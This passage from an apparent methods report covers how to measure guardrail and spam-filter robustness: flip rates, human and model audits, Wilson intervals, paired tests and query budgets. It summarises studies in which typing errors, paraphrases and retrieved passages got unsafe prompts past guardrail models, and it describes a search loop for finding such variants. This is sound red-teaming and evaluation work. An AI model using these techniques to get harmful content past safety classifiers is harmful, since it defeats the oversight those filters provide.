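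Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human annotators to build *Adversarial GLUE*, a test set of altered texts for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. Annotators first had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Five of them then labeled each altered text, which was kept only if at least four chose the original label.

The paper reports that about 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous, but that figure overstates the share that human annotators rejected. Automatic filters had already removed around 60–80% of the examples, either because they changed too many words or because they failed to fool two other models. A variant that fools only one model can still be a valid example of that model's failure. Of the texts that people read, about 30–40% failed because the annotators disagreed and another 20–30% because the correct label had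 changed, which suggests that between a third and a half passed.

Agreement also depended on the operator. On the film reviews, before any texts were removed, a standard measure of agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.50 for typing errors but only about 0.2 for two attacks that replaced words. An evaluator may therefore need more readers for synonyms than for misspellings. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) traces part of the problem to the replacement words. Four widely used methods of choosing them produced a large share that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning.

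Human readers can be inconsistent too. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators labeled the sentiment of each text in 100 successful attacks. Their labels stayed the same after a synonym replacement for 71% of the sentences the attack had constructed and 85% of the original ones. Some labels may have changed because the replacement changed the meaning, and others because annotators don't always label the same sentence the same way. The result doesn't distinguish between these causes, which is a good reason to include some unaltered messages in an audit.

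### The human audit

For the parcel claim, reviewers have to decide whether the written spam policy calls for a block. Morris and colleagues asked a slightly different question. A variant that offers a voucher instead of a prize has changed its meaning but is still spam, while one that no longer demands payment may be harmless. Showing each variant without the original also gives the reviewer the same text the filter receives. A side-by-side comparison makes small changes easier to spot but may lead reviewers to judge how similar the texts are.

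Reviewers should not know that they are looking at flips. If they do, they may assume that every message started as spam, or defer to the filter and pass the messages it passed. The evaluator can mix the variants with unaltered spam and ordinary delivery notices, hide the filter's decisions, and have two people label every message independently. The unaltered spam serves as a no-change control for the reviewers. If they pass two of 15 unaltered spam messages, they are probably rejecting some valid variants as well.

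Now suppose that a search has flipped 60 of 300 starting messages, an apparent rate of 20%, and that all 60 flips have satisfied the pass rule. Reviewers read a random sample of 30 and uphold 21, or 70%. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{60}{300} \times \frac{21}{30} = 14\%$$

A different sample of 30 could have given a different answer. For 21 out of 30, the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 52% to 83%. Multiplying by the apparent rate of 20% gives a corrected rate of roughly 10% to 17%. This range is slightly too wide, because the formula is meant for samples that are a small share of the whole, and the 30 are half of all the flips. But it covers only the uncertainty from auditing a sample, not from testing only 300 messages.

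The parcel claim allowed failures on at most 10% of messages, and the lower end of the range is very close to that. Reading the remaining 30 flips would remove the uncertainty that comes from auditing only a sample, which seems well worth an hour or two of work. Sampling makes more sense when there are thousands of flips.

The sample can also show which operators produced the bad variants. Of the 60 flips, perhaps 40 came from letter swaps and 20 from synonyms, and reviewers upheld 17 of the 20 letter swaps they checked but only four of the ten synonyms. The estimated number of valid flips is still 42 (34 from letter swaps and 8 from synonyms), but most of the synonym flips were probably invalid. Randomly sampling each group separately ensures that reviewers read enough variants from a less common operator.

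The corrected rate can be too low if the search stopped at distorted variants before reaching valid ones. The evaluator can resume the search for those messages with their remaining budgets, excluding the rejected variants, and audit any new flips.

### Flips that correct a mistake

Some tests count every changed decision, whether or not the first decision was right. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) did this in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* to test whether adding harmless retrieved documents to a guardrail model's input would change its decision. Many chatbots look up relevant documents and add them to the user's question before answering. In this report's terms, the researchers tested a single context operator.

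One study added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions from public datasets. It compared the decisions of five guardrail models with and without the passages, at a temperature of 0. The models changed their decisions in 10.9% of cases on average when used as input filters, and in 8.4% when used as output filters for chatbots' replies.

All the questions were harmful, so She and colleagues could tell which input flips were mistakes. On average, 72% of the input flips turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The replies had no labels, so the team drew 30 output flips for each guardrail, 150 in total, and labeled them by hand. In 64% of these, the guardrail was right without the passages and wrong with them. The other output flips corrected earlier mistakes.

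| Guardrail | Sampled flips that were regressions |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 of 30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 30 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 24 of 30 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 of 30 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 of 30 |

The samples are small, but the difference between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 is too large to be due to chance. The Wilson intervals are about 19% to 51% for Llama Guard 3 and 63% to 90% for Llama Guard 4, so an average of 64% would be misleading for either. GPT-oss-20B changed its decision on about 15% of replies, and applying its own share of regressions gives a corrected rate of about 11%.

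The direction of the flips, which a flip rate alone doesn't show, also depended on the questions. When She et al. added passages to 1,569 harmless questions, the input filters changed about 14% of their decisions, but only a third of those flips were regressions. They suggest that harmless passages push guardrails towards answering "safe", which makes them miss harmful questions but also keeps them from wrongly blocking harmless ones.

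The parcel test avoids the problem by excluding spam that the filter already passes. The original decision is then always correct, so any flip that reviewers uphold must be a regression.

### When a model does the labeling

With thousands of flips, an evaluator may want a language model to do the reviewers' job. Its mistakes will bias the result in a way that Chouldechova and colleagues express in a formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. (These rates describe the judge, not the filter under test.) The expected value of the measured rate is

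$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two chatbots. The judge is right 80% of the time about each chatbot, yet the attack success rate appears to be 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. These figures are enough to calculate the judge's error rates.

| | True rate | Judge's TPR | Judge's FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
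| First system | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Second system | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |

The systems are equally safe, but the judge is more likely to label the first one's replies as successes. Its overall accuracy is the same on both systems, so that figure would not have revealed the difference.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

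$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In a filter test, the "successes" are flips in which the variant still deserves a block. Suppose a model reviews the 60 parcel flips and upholds 48, or 80%. In a trial on variants with known answers, it upheld 95% of the good ones and 45% of the distorted ones. The estimated share of valid flips is (0.80 − 0.45) / (0.95 − 0.45) = 70%, which again brings the flip rate down to 14%. Without the correction, the rate would be 16%.

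The estimate is sensitive to the error rates. If the model actually upholds 55% of distorted flips, the corrected flip rate is 12.5%. This could easily happen, because the flips have already passed an automatic meaning check and so tend to contain distortions that machines miss. Measuring the model's errors on flips labeled by people is therefore safer than measuring them on distortions the evaluator made up. If the same model also did the meaning check, it will probably uphold nearly all the flips, valid or distorted. TPR and FPR are then almost equal, so the share of flips upheld gives almost no information about how many are valid.

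A judge's error rate on one filter or operator may not hold for another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often mistook a distinctive safe response by the chatbot Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. For a filter test, that means having people label some flips from every filter and every class of operator, even when a model labels the rest.

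## Calculating flip rates and their uncertainty

After the re-check, the evaluator has the filter's decision on each starting message and each of its variants. A flip rate is the number of flips divided by one of several possible totals, and the choice of total can double the result.

### Several rates from the same results

Let $d_i$ be the decision on starting message $i$, and let $f_{ij}$ be 1 if the decision on its $j$-th variant is different and 0 if it is the same. If there are $n$ starting messages and message $i$ has $m_i$ variants, the per-variant flip rate is

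$$F_{\text{variant}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i}$$

The any-flip rate counts each message once, however many of its variants flip:

$$F_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j f_{ij}$$

Both formulas mix two kinds of flip, from block to pass and from pass to block. To separate them, the evaluator divides each kind by the number of messages that could have flipped in that direction:

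$$F_{\text{block}\to\text{pass}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,d_i=\text{block}}\max_j f_{ij}}{\#\{i: d_i=\text{block}\}} \qquad F_{\text{pass}\to\text{block}} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,d_i=\text{pass}}\max_j f_{ij}}{\#\{i: d_i=\text{pass}\}}$$

The figure in the parcel claim is the first of these, the any-flip rate among messages the filter initially blocked. The invented test below has five spam messages and two genuine delivery notices, each with four variants (B means block and P means pass).

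| Message | Original | Variants | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam 1 | B | B P B B | 1 |
| Spam 2 | B | P P P P | 4 |
| Spam 3 | B | B B B B | 0 |
| Spam 4 | B | B B B B | 0 |
| Spam 5 | P | P P P B | 1 |
| Notice 1 | P | P P P P | 0 |
| Notice 2 | P | B B P P | 2 |

These 35 decisions give all of the following figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per-variant flip rate | 8 of 28 variants | 29% |
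| Any-flip rate | 4 of 7 messages | 57% |
| Any-flip rate, first blocked | 2 of 4 messages | 50% |
| Any-flip rate, first passed | 2 of 3 messages | 67% |
| False negative rate, unaltered | 1 of 5 spam messages | 20% |
| False negative rate, variants | 8 of 20 spam variants | 40% |
| False positive rate, variants | 2 of 8 notice variants | 25% |

The 67% in the fourth row includes both a correction and a new mistake. One variant of spam 5 made the filter block a message it should already have blocked, while two variants of notice 2 made it block a genuine notice.

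The per-variant rate and the any-flip rate can differ much more than this. If 100 messages have ten variants each and 100 of the 1,000 variants flip, the per-variant rate is 10%. The any-flip rate is also 10% if all the flips come from ten messages, but it is 100% if every message has one flip. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar difference when they asked a chatbot each of 100 harmful questions 49 times. Raising the temperature left the success rate of a single attempt at about 20% except at the highest settings, but the share of questions with at least one success rose because the successes were spread over more questions.

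The per-variant rate suits claims about accidental changes, such as customers' typing errors, if the variants are a random sample and not the output of a guided search. The any-flip rate suits claims about senders who keep trying until something works.

### False negatives and attack success

A flip rate measures how often a filter's decision changes when its input is altered. Unlike a false negative rate, it can be calculated without knowing which decisions are correct. A filter that passes all spam, altered or not, has a flip rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

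Published studies often give only false negative rates, before and after the alterations. Let $u$ be the share of unwanted messages that the filter misses unaltered, and $v$ the share for which it misses at least one variant. Some messages may be missed at first but blocked in every altered version. If $c$ is their share, the flip rate among messages first blocked is

$$\frac{v-u+c}{1-u}$$

Studies rarely report $c$. If all the original misses are still missed after perturbation, $c$ is zero and the formula gives the lowest flip rate compatible with the published figures. In the invented test, $u$ is 20%, $v$ is 60% and $c$ is zero, so the flip rate is 40/80, or 50%, as in the table.

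An attack success rate differs in another way. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it is the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. In the invented test, the goal might be to get each spam message past the filter. If any of a message's four variants can achieve the goal, three of the five messages get through, a rate of 60%. If only the first variant counts, two get through, a rate of 40%. Both figures include spam 5, which passed unaltered.

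The rule for combining attempts can account for most of a published difference in success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 replies to each question, and a second model picked the most promising one for judging, while the older method collected only one reply. If a question has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 392 attempts will produce at least one success about 98% of the time, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

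### Typing errors in 15 models

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guardrail models and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral set up to do the same job. They used 100 plainly unsafe prompts from a public test suite and 100 safe ones as a control. In one part of the study, a program picked out the keywords in each prompt and put one random typing error in each keyword. The five operators were deleting a letter, inserting one, replacing one, swapping two neighboring letters, and a mix of these errors. Inserted and replacement letters came from nearby keys on a US keyboard.

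For the unsafe prompts, Bassani and Sanchez also calculated results for an attacker who can choose the most effective of the five operators for each prompt. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that four of the models missed. The last column comes from the formula above, and its range covers every possible value of $c$.

| Model | Unaltered | Each operator alone | Worst operator for each prompt | Flip rate among prompts first blocked |
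|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 6–13% | 20% | 19–20% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 11–23% | 44% | 42–45% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 33–42% | 56% | 41–76% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Typing errors raised the number of prompts missed by Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded of the guardrail models at the time, from one to 20. ShieldGemma 2B missed 56 prompts with typing errors, but it had already missed 26 when they were spelled correctly. If it still missed those 26, the errors flipped 30 of the 74 prompts it had first blocked, or about 41%, which is its lowest possible flip rate. Llama Guard 3 1B missed 12 fewer prompts than ShieldGemma in the worst case, yet its flip rate is at least that high. Much of the difference between these two models' false negative rates comes from how they handle correctly spelled prompts.

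The upper limit for ShieldGemma is high because typing errors could have corrected as many as 26 original misses. If they corrected all 26, all 56 later misses would be flips, and the rate would be 76%. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require the individual decisions.

### Robustness bought by over-blocking

Granite Guardian 3 2B looks like the best model in the table on unsafe prompts because it missed none of the misspelled ones. But it also blocked 40% to 62% of the misspelled safe prompts, depending on the operator, compared with 3% of the unaltered safe prompts. The table shows results on both safe and unsafe prompts for the operator that replaces letters.

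| Model | Unsafe prompts missed, unaltered → misspelled | Safe prompts blocked, unaltered → misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% → 13% | 0% → 2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% → 42% | 0% → 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% → 0% | 3% → 62% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% → 1% | 1% → 19% |

A filter that recognized the misspelled words would make nearly the same decisions as before on both safe and unsafe prompts. Granite Guardian 3 2B evidently treats misspelling as a sign of danger, but that can't be the whole explanation, because 38% of the misspelled safe prompts passed and none of the unsafe ones did. The newer version 3.1 also missed almost no unsafe prompts, and it blocked far fewer safe ones. None of the 11 models outside the Granite family blocked more than 3% of the safe prompts under any typing operator.

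The harm from over-blocking depends on how common unsafe messages are. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 misspelled prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and the rates for replaced letters apply. Granite Guardian 3 2B would catch all 100 unsafe prompts and block about 6,140 safe ones. Llama Guard 3 8B would miss 13 unsafe prompts and block about 200 safe ones. Someone running a general chatbot would probably prefer Llama Guard, but someone running a service where a single miss could be disastrous might prefer Granite Guardian.

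If the filters return scores, the evaluator can compare them more fairly by setting their thresholds so that each blocks the same share of altered acceptable messages, say 5%. The filter that then misses fewer altered harmful messages is better at distinguishing them from acceptable ones. The evaluator should choose the thresholds using messages that are not in the test set.

Bassani and Sanchez did not calculate a worst case for the safe prompts, so there is no control-set figure to compare with the 20% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The share of safe prompts blocked under at least one operator would measure how much of the control set is at risk, even though an attacker would have no reason to search for a typing error that gets a safe request blocked. For Granite Guardian 3 2B, that share must be at least 62%.

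The same problem can arise in systems that don't block anything. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) measured how often rewording a question changed the answers of medical models that answer questions about images. The model with the lowest flip rate, 1.5%, gave answers classed as "Dangerous" 98.5% of the time, meaning that they stayed the same when the question was reworded but didn't depend on the image. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, lower flip rates tended to go with more answers of this kind.

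### Flip rates by confidence

A single flip rate can also hide differences between messages that are easy for a filter to classify and those that are hard. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) calculated any-flip rates for six guardrail models that score chatbots' replies from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be safe. A score of 0.5 or more counts as safe. A language model paraphrased the replies, and the researchers counted how many had at least one paraphrase on the other side of the threshold. They sorted the original replies by score into three groups: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

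| Model | Confidently safe | Ambiguous | Confidently unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |

Replies near the threshold should flip easily, so the high rates in the middle column are expected. The last column is more worrying because it suggests that rewording often gets a reply past the model even when the model had rated the original as very likely unsafe.

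How worrying the any-flip rate is depends on how many replies are in each group and how many automatic paraphrases each reply has, but Pinneri and Louizos give neither number. Each extra paraphrase is another chance to flip. If each has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the any-flip rate is about 23% with five paraphrases and 64% with 20. The paper also includes two sets of paraphrases written by people, described as containing 15 to 18 each, but the table is based on the automatic ones.

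Each rate's precision depends on the number of replies in its group, which can be partly inferred from the percentages. In the last column, 35.71% is 5/14, 53.12% is 17/32 rounded down, 38.90% is within 0.01 points of 7/18, and the other three are simple fractions such as 3/5. This pattern would be unlikely if the groups contained hundreds of replies, so they probably contain a few dozen at most. If the 60% for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B is three replies out of five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 88%. The confidently safe group for the same model must be much larger, because a rate of 0.06% is impossible with fewer than about 1,500 replies.

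The difference in size also affects the paper's "average" flip rate, which is the unweighted mean of the three groups' rates. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, this average is 27.87%. The paper's appendix gives rates of 79.66% for replies scored below 0.5 and 1.48% for the rest. If there were 60 replies below the threshold and 1,940 above it, the any-flip rate for all replies would be about 4%.

Even with no change in any decision, the rates for the three groups can change. Pinneri and Louizos show this with temperature scaling, which makes a model's scores less extreme. (This temperature has nothing to do with the randomness of a model's output.) The method converts each score $p$ to

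$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\sigma$ is the function that turns the result back into a probability. A score above 0.5 always stays above it, so every reply and paraphrase keeps its label. For ShieldGemma 9B, with $T=5$, the average flip rate nevertheless fell from 29.82% to 1.07%. At that setting, only original scores below about 0.004 or above 0.996 still count as confident. The ambiguous group filled up with replies that had been confidently safe and rarely flipped, which cut its rate from 50% to about 3%.

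Pinneri and Louizos also trained the models to give all paraphrases of a reply a similar score, and report that this reduced variability by about 58%, which matches the fall in the plain averages. When they split the replies at a score of 0.5 instead, flips became less common among replies classed as unsafe, but for five of the six models they became more common among replies classed as safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate in the safe group rose from 0.54% to 1.59%. Because the safe group is probably far larger, the total number of flips may have risen.

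In one of their training methods, Pinneri and Louizos trained each score towards the mean for its set of paraphrases. This often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores upwards until some models classed hardly anything as confidently unsafe, the opposite of over-blocking. Those models also became less accurate on a standard benchmark. Pinneri and Louizos call this kind of robustness "trivial" and recommend a more cautious training target.

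Some recorded flips may also be correct decisions, because a paraphrase can change the meaning of the original. The model that wrote the paraphrases also checked their meaning, and on a public set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the paper's standard of similarity. Accepting only its most confident judgments raised this to 92% but rejected over 93% of the pairs that met the standard. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the second sentence allows anyone with permission to enter.

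### Intervals for a single rate

Testing a different sample of messages would give a somewhat different flip rate. For $k$ flips in $n$ messages, with $\hat p = k/n$, the 95% Wilson interval runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

If evaluators repeated a test many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. For 20 flips in 100 messages, the interval is 13.3% to 28.9%. The same interval applies to Llama Guard 3 8B, which missed 20 of 100 prompts, if those 100 are treated as a random sample of plainly unsafe prompts. With 60 flips in 300 messages, the rate is still 20%, but the interval narrows to 15.9% to 24.9%.

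Many evaluations use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which relies on the normal approximation. It fails when there are no flips, because the interval then contains only zero. A filter with a true flip rate of 3% will still show no flips in 100 messages about 5% of the time. When there are no flips, dividing 3 by the number of messages gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the flip rate, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 messages without a flip.

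Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the simple formula on simulated data with a known true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, either of which takes only a few lines of code.

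*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the simple formula but assumes there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues also accept the normal approximation for thousands of questions, so the two papers disagree less than their advice suggests. A filter test with a human audit will usually have a few hundred messages, and the Wilson interval is no harder to calculate.

In the parcel test, suppose reviewers have now read all 60 flips from the 300 messages and upheld 42. The corrected flip rate is 14%, with an interval of 10.5% to 18.4%. The claimed maximum was 10%, so the filter has failed, though not by a wide margin. The interval accounts only for the choice of starting messages, not for reviewers' mistakes or the chance that another run of the random search would have found different flips.

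### Variants of one message are not independent

The Wilson formula assumes that results are independent. This assumption is reasonable for an any-flip rate if the starting messages are a random sample, but it is usually wrong for a per-variant rate. For example, if one misspelling of "prize" gets a message past a filter, other misspellings of the same word probably will too.

Suppose an evaluator tests 50 variants of each of 20 messages, and all the variants of two messages flip while none of the others do. The flip rate is 10%, whether counted by variant (100 of 1,000) or by vulnerable message (2 of 20). Because all the variants of a given message gave the same result, the interval should be based on the 20 messages, which gives 2.8% to 30.1%. Testing another thousand variants of the same messages would not narrow it. Treating the variants as independent would give an interval of 8.3% to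 12.0%, which is too narrow.

Miller gives a formula for the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) that allows for this. If $N$ is the total number of variants and $F$ the per-variant flip rate, it is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{k\neq j}(f_{ij}-F)(f_{ik}-F)}$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The triple sum compares every pair of variants of the same message and is large when they tend to give the same result. In the example, the ordinary standard error is 0.95 percentage points and the clustered one is 6.7, about seven times as large.

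The effect is smaller in most real data but can still be substantial. Miller reports results from a math test with 250 problems in ten languages, which is much like a set of variants. Accounting for the grouping of versions of the same problem nearly doubled the standard error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled it.

Resampling is another way to get an interval, and it works for rates that have no simple formula. The evaluator does the following:

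1. Draw as many starting messages as there are in the test, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the variants of each message drawn.
3. Calculate the flip rate.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual variants instead would again wrongly treat them as independent. Kaplan (2026) avoids this mistake in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests whether further training has changed a model's behavior. He asks 30 questions about each of two traits, wording each question six ways, and resamples whole questions because answers to different wordings of the same question are correlated.

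Resampling is unreliable with too few messages. With the 20 in the example, it gives an interval of about 0% to 25%, which is lower at both ends than the Wilson interval for two in 20. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula was also unreliable for small samples. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

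If 40 of the starting messages are copies of the same spam template, the evaluator should resample templates instead of individual messages. The evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each message. A search that stops at the first flip may test one variant of a fragile message and 50 of a robust one, so the robust message has 50 times the weight in the per-variant rate. Averaging the per-message rates gives every message the same weight, but stopping early still distorts the result, because a fragile message may get a flip rate of 100% from a single variant. The best solution is to test a fixed number of random variants of every message.

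### Comparing two filters

Suppose filters A and B blocked the same 200 spam messages. A search finds flips for 40 of them with A and 28 with B, and 20 messages are in both groups.

| | B flips | B does not flip |
|---|---|---|
| **A flips** | 20 | 20 |
| **A does not flip** | 8 | 152 |

The flip rates are 20% and 14%. If the evaluator treats them as coming from two separate samples, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 11% of the time if the filters were equally robust. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the test doesn't provide enough evidence to say that B is better.

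But the filters saw the same messages, and the 172 messages on which they gave the same result don't favor either. That leaves 28 messages, of which 20 flipped only A and 8 flipped only B. If the filters were equally robust, each of the 28 would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{28}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{28} \approx 0.036$$

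This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It gives a clearer answer because some messages are easier to flip than others for both filters, and comparing message by message removes that variation. The estimated difference of six percentage points has a standard error of 2.6 points with the paired method and 3.7 with the unpaired one. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and recommends publishing the paired differences with the main results.

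The gain depends on how much the flips overlap. If only four messages had flipped both filters, 36 would have flipped only A and 24 only B, and the p-value would have been well above 0.1. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the rates alone (20% and 14%), so a report should include the two-by-two table of counts.

Pairing also requires that both filters could have flipped on each message. If A first blocked 190 of the messages and B blocked 170, the evaluator should compare them on the messages that both blocked and report the rest separately. Otherwise, a filter that blocks only the most obvious spam may get a low flip rate because obvious spam is easier to recognize after it has been altered. Because results are paired by starting message, the variants can differ if each filter has its own guided search.

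Free software can do most of these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that reads individual results and produces intervals, paired tests and comparisons of many models, with adjustments for grouped data.

### The worst of many operators

A summary that reports the highest flip rate from a test of 20 operators will tend to overstate that operator's true rate. Suppose every operator has a true flip rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100 messages. Chance alone will make some of the measured rates higher than others, and the highest will be about 16% on average. Using the same messages for every operator reduces this bias but usually doesn't eliminate it.

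An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not correct for choosing the worst of 20 operators. One remedy is to use half of the messages to find the worst operator and the other half to measure its flip rate. Another is to report all 20 flip rates with wider intervals. If each interval has a confidence level of 99.75%, the chance that any of the 20 misses its true rate is at most 5%.

Kaplan faced a similar problem in a preliminary run covering seven traits. The overall score did not change, but two traits showed clear shifts. Because he had picked those two after seeing the results, he wrote new questions for them and based his reported findings only on the new answers. An evaluator who discovers that one operator is especially damaging can likewise test it on new starting messages and report only those results.

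Llama Guard 3 8B missed 13 of 100 prompts under letter replacement, the most damaging single operator, and 20 when the most damaging operator was chosen separately for each prompt. The second figure is a valid any-flip measure for a sender who can try all five operators, but it would overstate the risk from one who makes a single typing error. The single-operator figures are also uncertain. The interval for letter replacement runs from 7.8% to 21.0%, and the interval for the least damaging operator, with six misses, runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. These intervals overlap, and establishing which operator is worse would take a paired test on the individual prompts.

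## Setting and reporting the budget

A flip rate depends on how long the search runs. Of the 79 variants of "Claim your free parcel prize today", 11 pass the toy filter, so one random draw finds a flip 14% of the time. Ten draws find at least one 78% of the time, and 30 draws do so 99% of the time. All three figures describe the same filter, message and operators, so a reader who sees only "14%" or "99%" can't tell whether the filter is strong or weak. An evaluator can also lower the rate by stopping the search early or raise it by searching longer.

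### Units

An evaluator can measure spending in several units.

| Unit | What it covers | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the filter | Every submission of a message to the system under test | Always, per message and in total |
| Variants generated | Everything the operators produced, including what the meaning check rejected | Always |
| Calls to helper models | Models that write paraphrases, check meaning or stand in for the filter | Whenever the test uses them, with token counts |
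| Computing time | The search program and any models the evaluator runs, with the hardware | When the search runs its own models |
| Money | Fees for queries and helper models, rented computers | In total, with the date, because prices change |
| Human hours | Designing operators, steering the search, reviewing flips | Always, with steering separate from reviewing |

Queries come first because they are the part of the search that the company running the filter can observe. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) counts only calls to the chatbot under attack, not computation done elsewhere, because each call gives the chatbot's operator another chance to notice the attack and step in. Each query to a filter gives its operator the same chance.

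The other units matter because a search can use less of one by using more of another. A sender could have a language model write 1,000 versions of a message, rank them with a similar filter on a home computer, and submit only the best three. A budget reported only in queries would count those three submissions and leave out the work of writing and ranking the 1,000 versions.

### What counts as a query

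A variant that the meaning check rejects never reaches the filter, so it counts as a variant generated but not as a query. Queries that only gather information still count, including those that submit a message with a word deleted to see how much the word matters. If the program produces the same variant twice and reuses the stored answer, that counts as one query.

Repeated submissions count towards the search's limit if the search uses the answers to decide what to do next. If the evaluator repeats a submission afterwards to confirm a flip, that repeat counts towards the test's total but not the search's limit, because a sender whose message has arrived does not need to check.

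Tuning runs, which try out different search settings, need separate starting messages and a separate entry in the reported query budget. Tuning on the test messages effectively increases the search budget. Similarly, if an evaluator runs a 50-query search ten times with different random seeds and counts a message as flipped when any run flips it, the budget is 500 queries per message.

The budget should also list queries to a substitute model separately. A substitute model is a classifier that the search runs against before it queries the real filter, and the filter's operator can't see or limit those queries. A flip found with 20 queries to the filter after 5,000 to a substitute is a different result from one found with 20 queries alone, so evaluators should state whether the sender they describe could have such a model.

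For the parcel test, with 300 starting messages and a limit of 50 variants per message, the accounts might look like this:

| Activity | Queries to the filter | Counts towards the limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages, once each | 300 | No |
| Variants submitted by the search | 13,200 | Yes |
| Re-check of 60 flips, variant and original five times each | 600 | No |
| No-change control on 100 messages | 5,000 | No |
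| Tuning on separate messages | 4,000 | No |
| Total | 23,100 | |

The program generated 22,000 variants, rejected 8,800 and submitted the remaining 13,200. Readers need the limit of 50 to judge the filter and the figure of 23,100 to plan a repeat of the test.

The 60 searches that found a flip used 20 queries each on average, and the other 240 used all 50. Reporting "20 queries per flip" would therefore leave out most of the queries. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a conversation, divides the average budget used per attempt, failures included, by the success rate. The parcel search used an average of 44 queries per message, and reviewers upheld flips for 14% of the messages, so it used about 314 queries per valid flip.

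### Choosing a limit

The query limit should be based on the sender described in the claim, and evaluators can use the service's rate limits to calculate it. If a service lets each account submit 200 messages a day, and the claim is about someone with one account who gives up after a week, the limit is 1,400 queries.

Account bans are less exact because they depend on chance. Suppose each blocked message carries a 2% risk of a ban. An account then lasts for 50 blocked messages on average, and the chance that it survives 50 of them is

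$$0.98^{50} = 0.36$$

If each query carries a 2% chance of a ban, an account lasts about 50 queries on average, and a sender with five accounts can expect about 250 tries. Bans don't stop the search, but the sender has to pay for another account every 50 queries or so. The 2% figure would have to come from the operator's own records, and Menon and Cheng leave open how well particular detection methods work. An evaluator who tests with the vendor's permission probably won't be banned, so the search program has to impose the limits itself.

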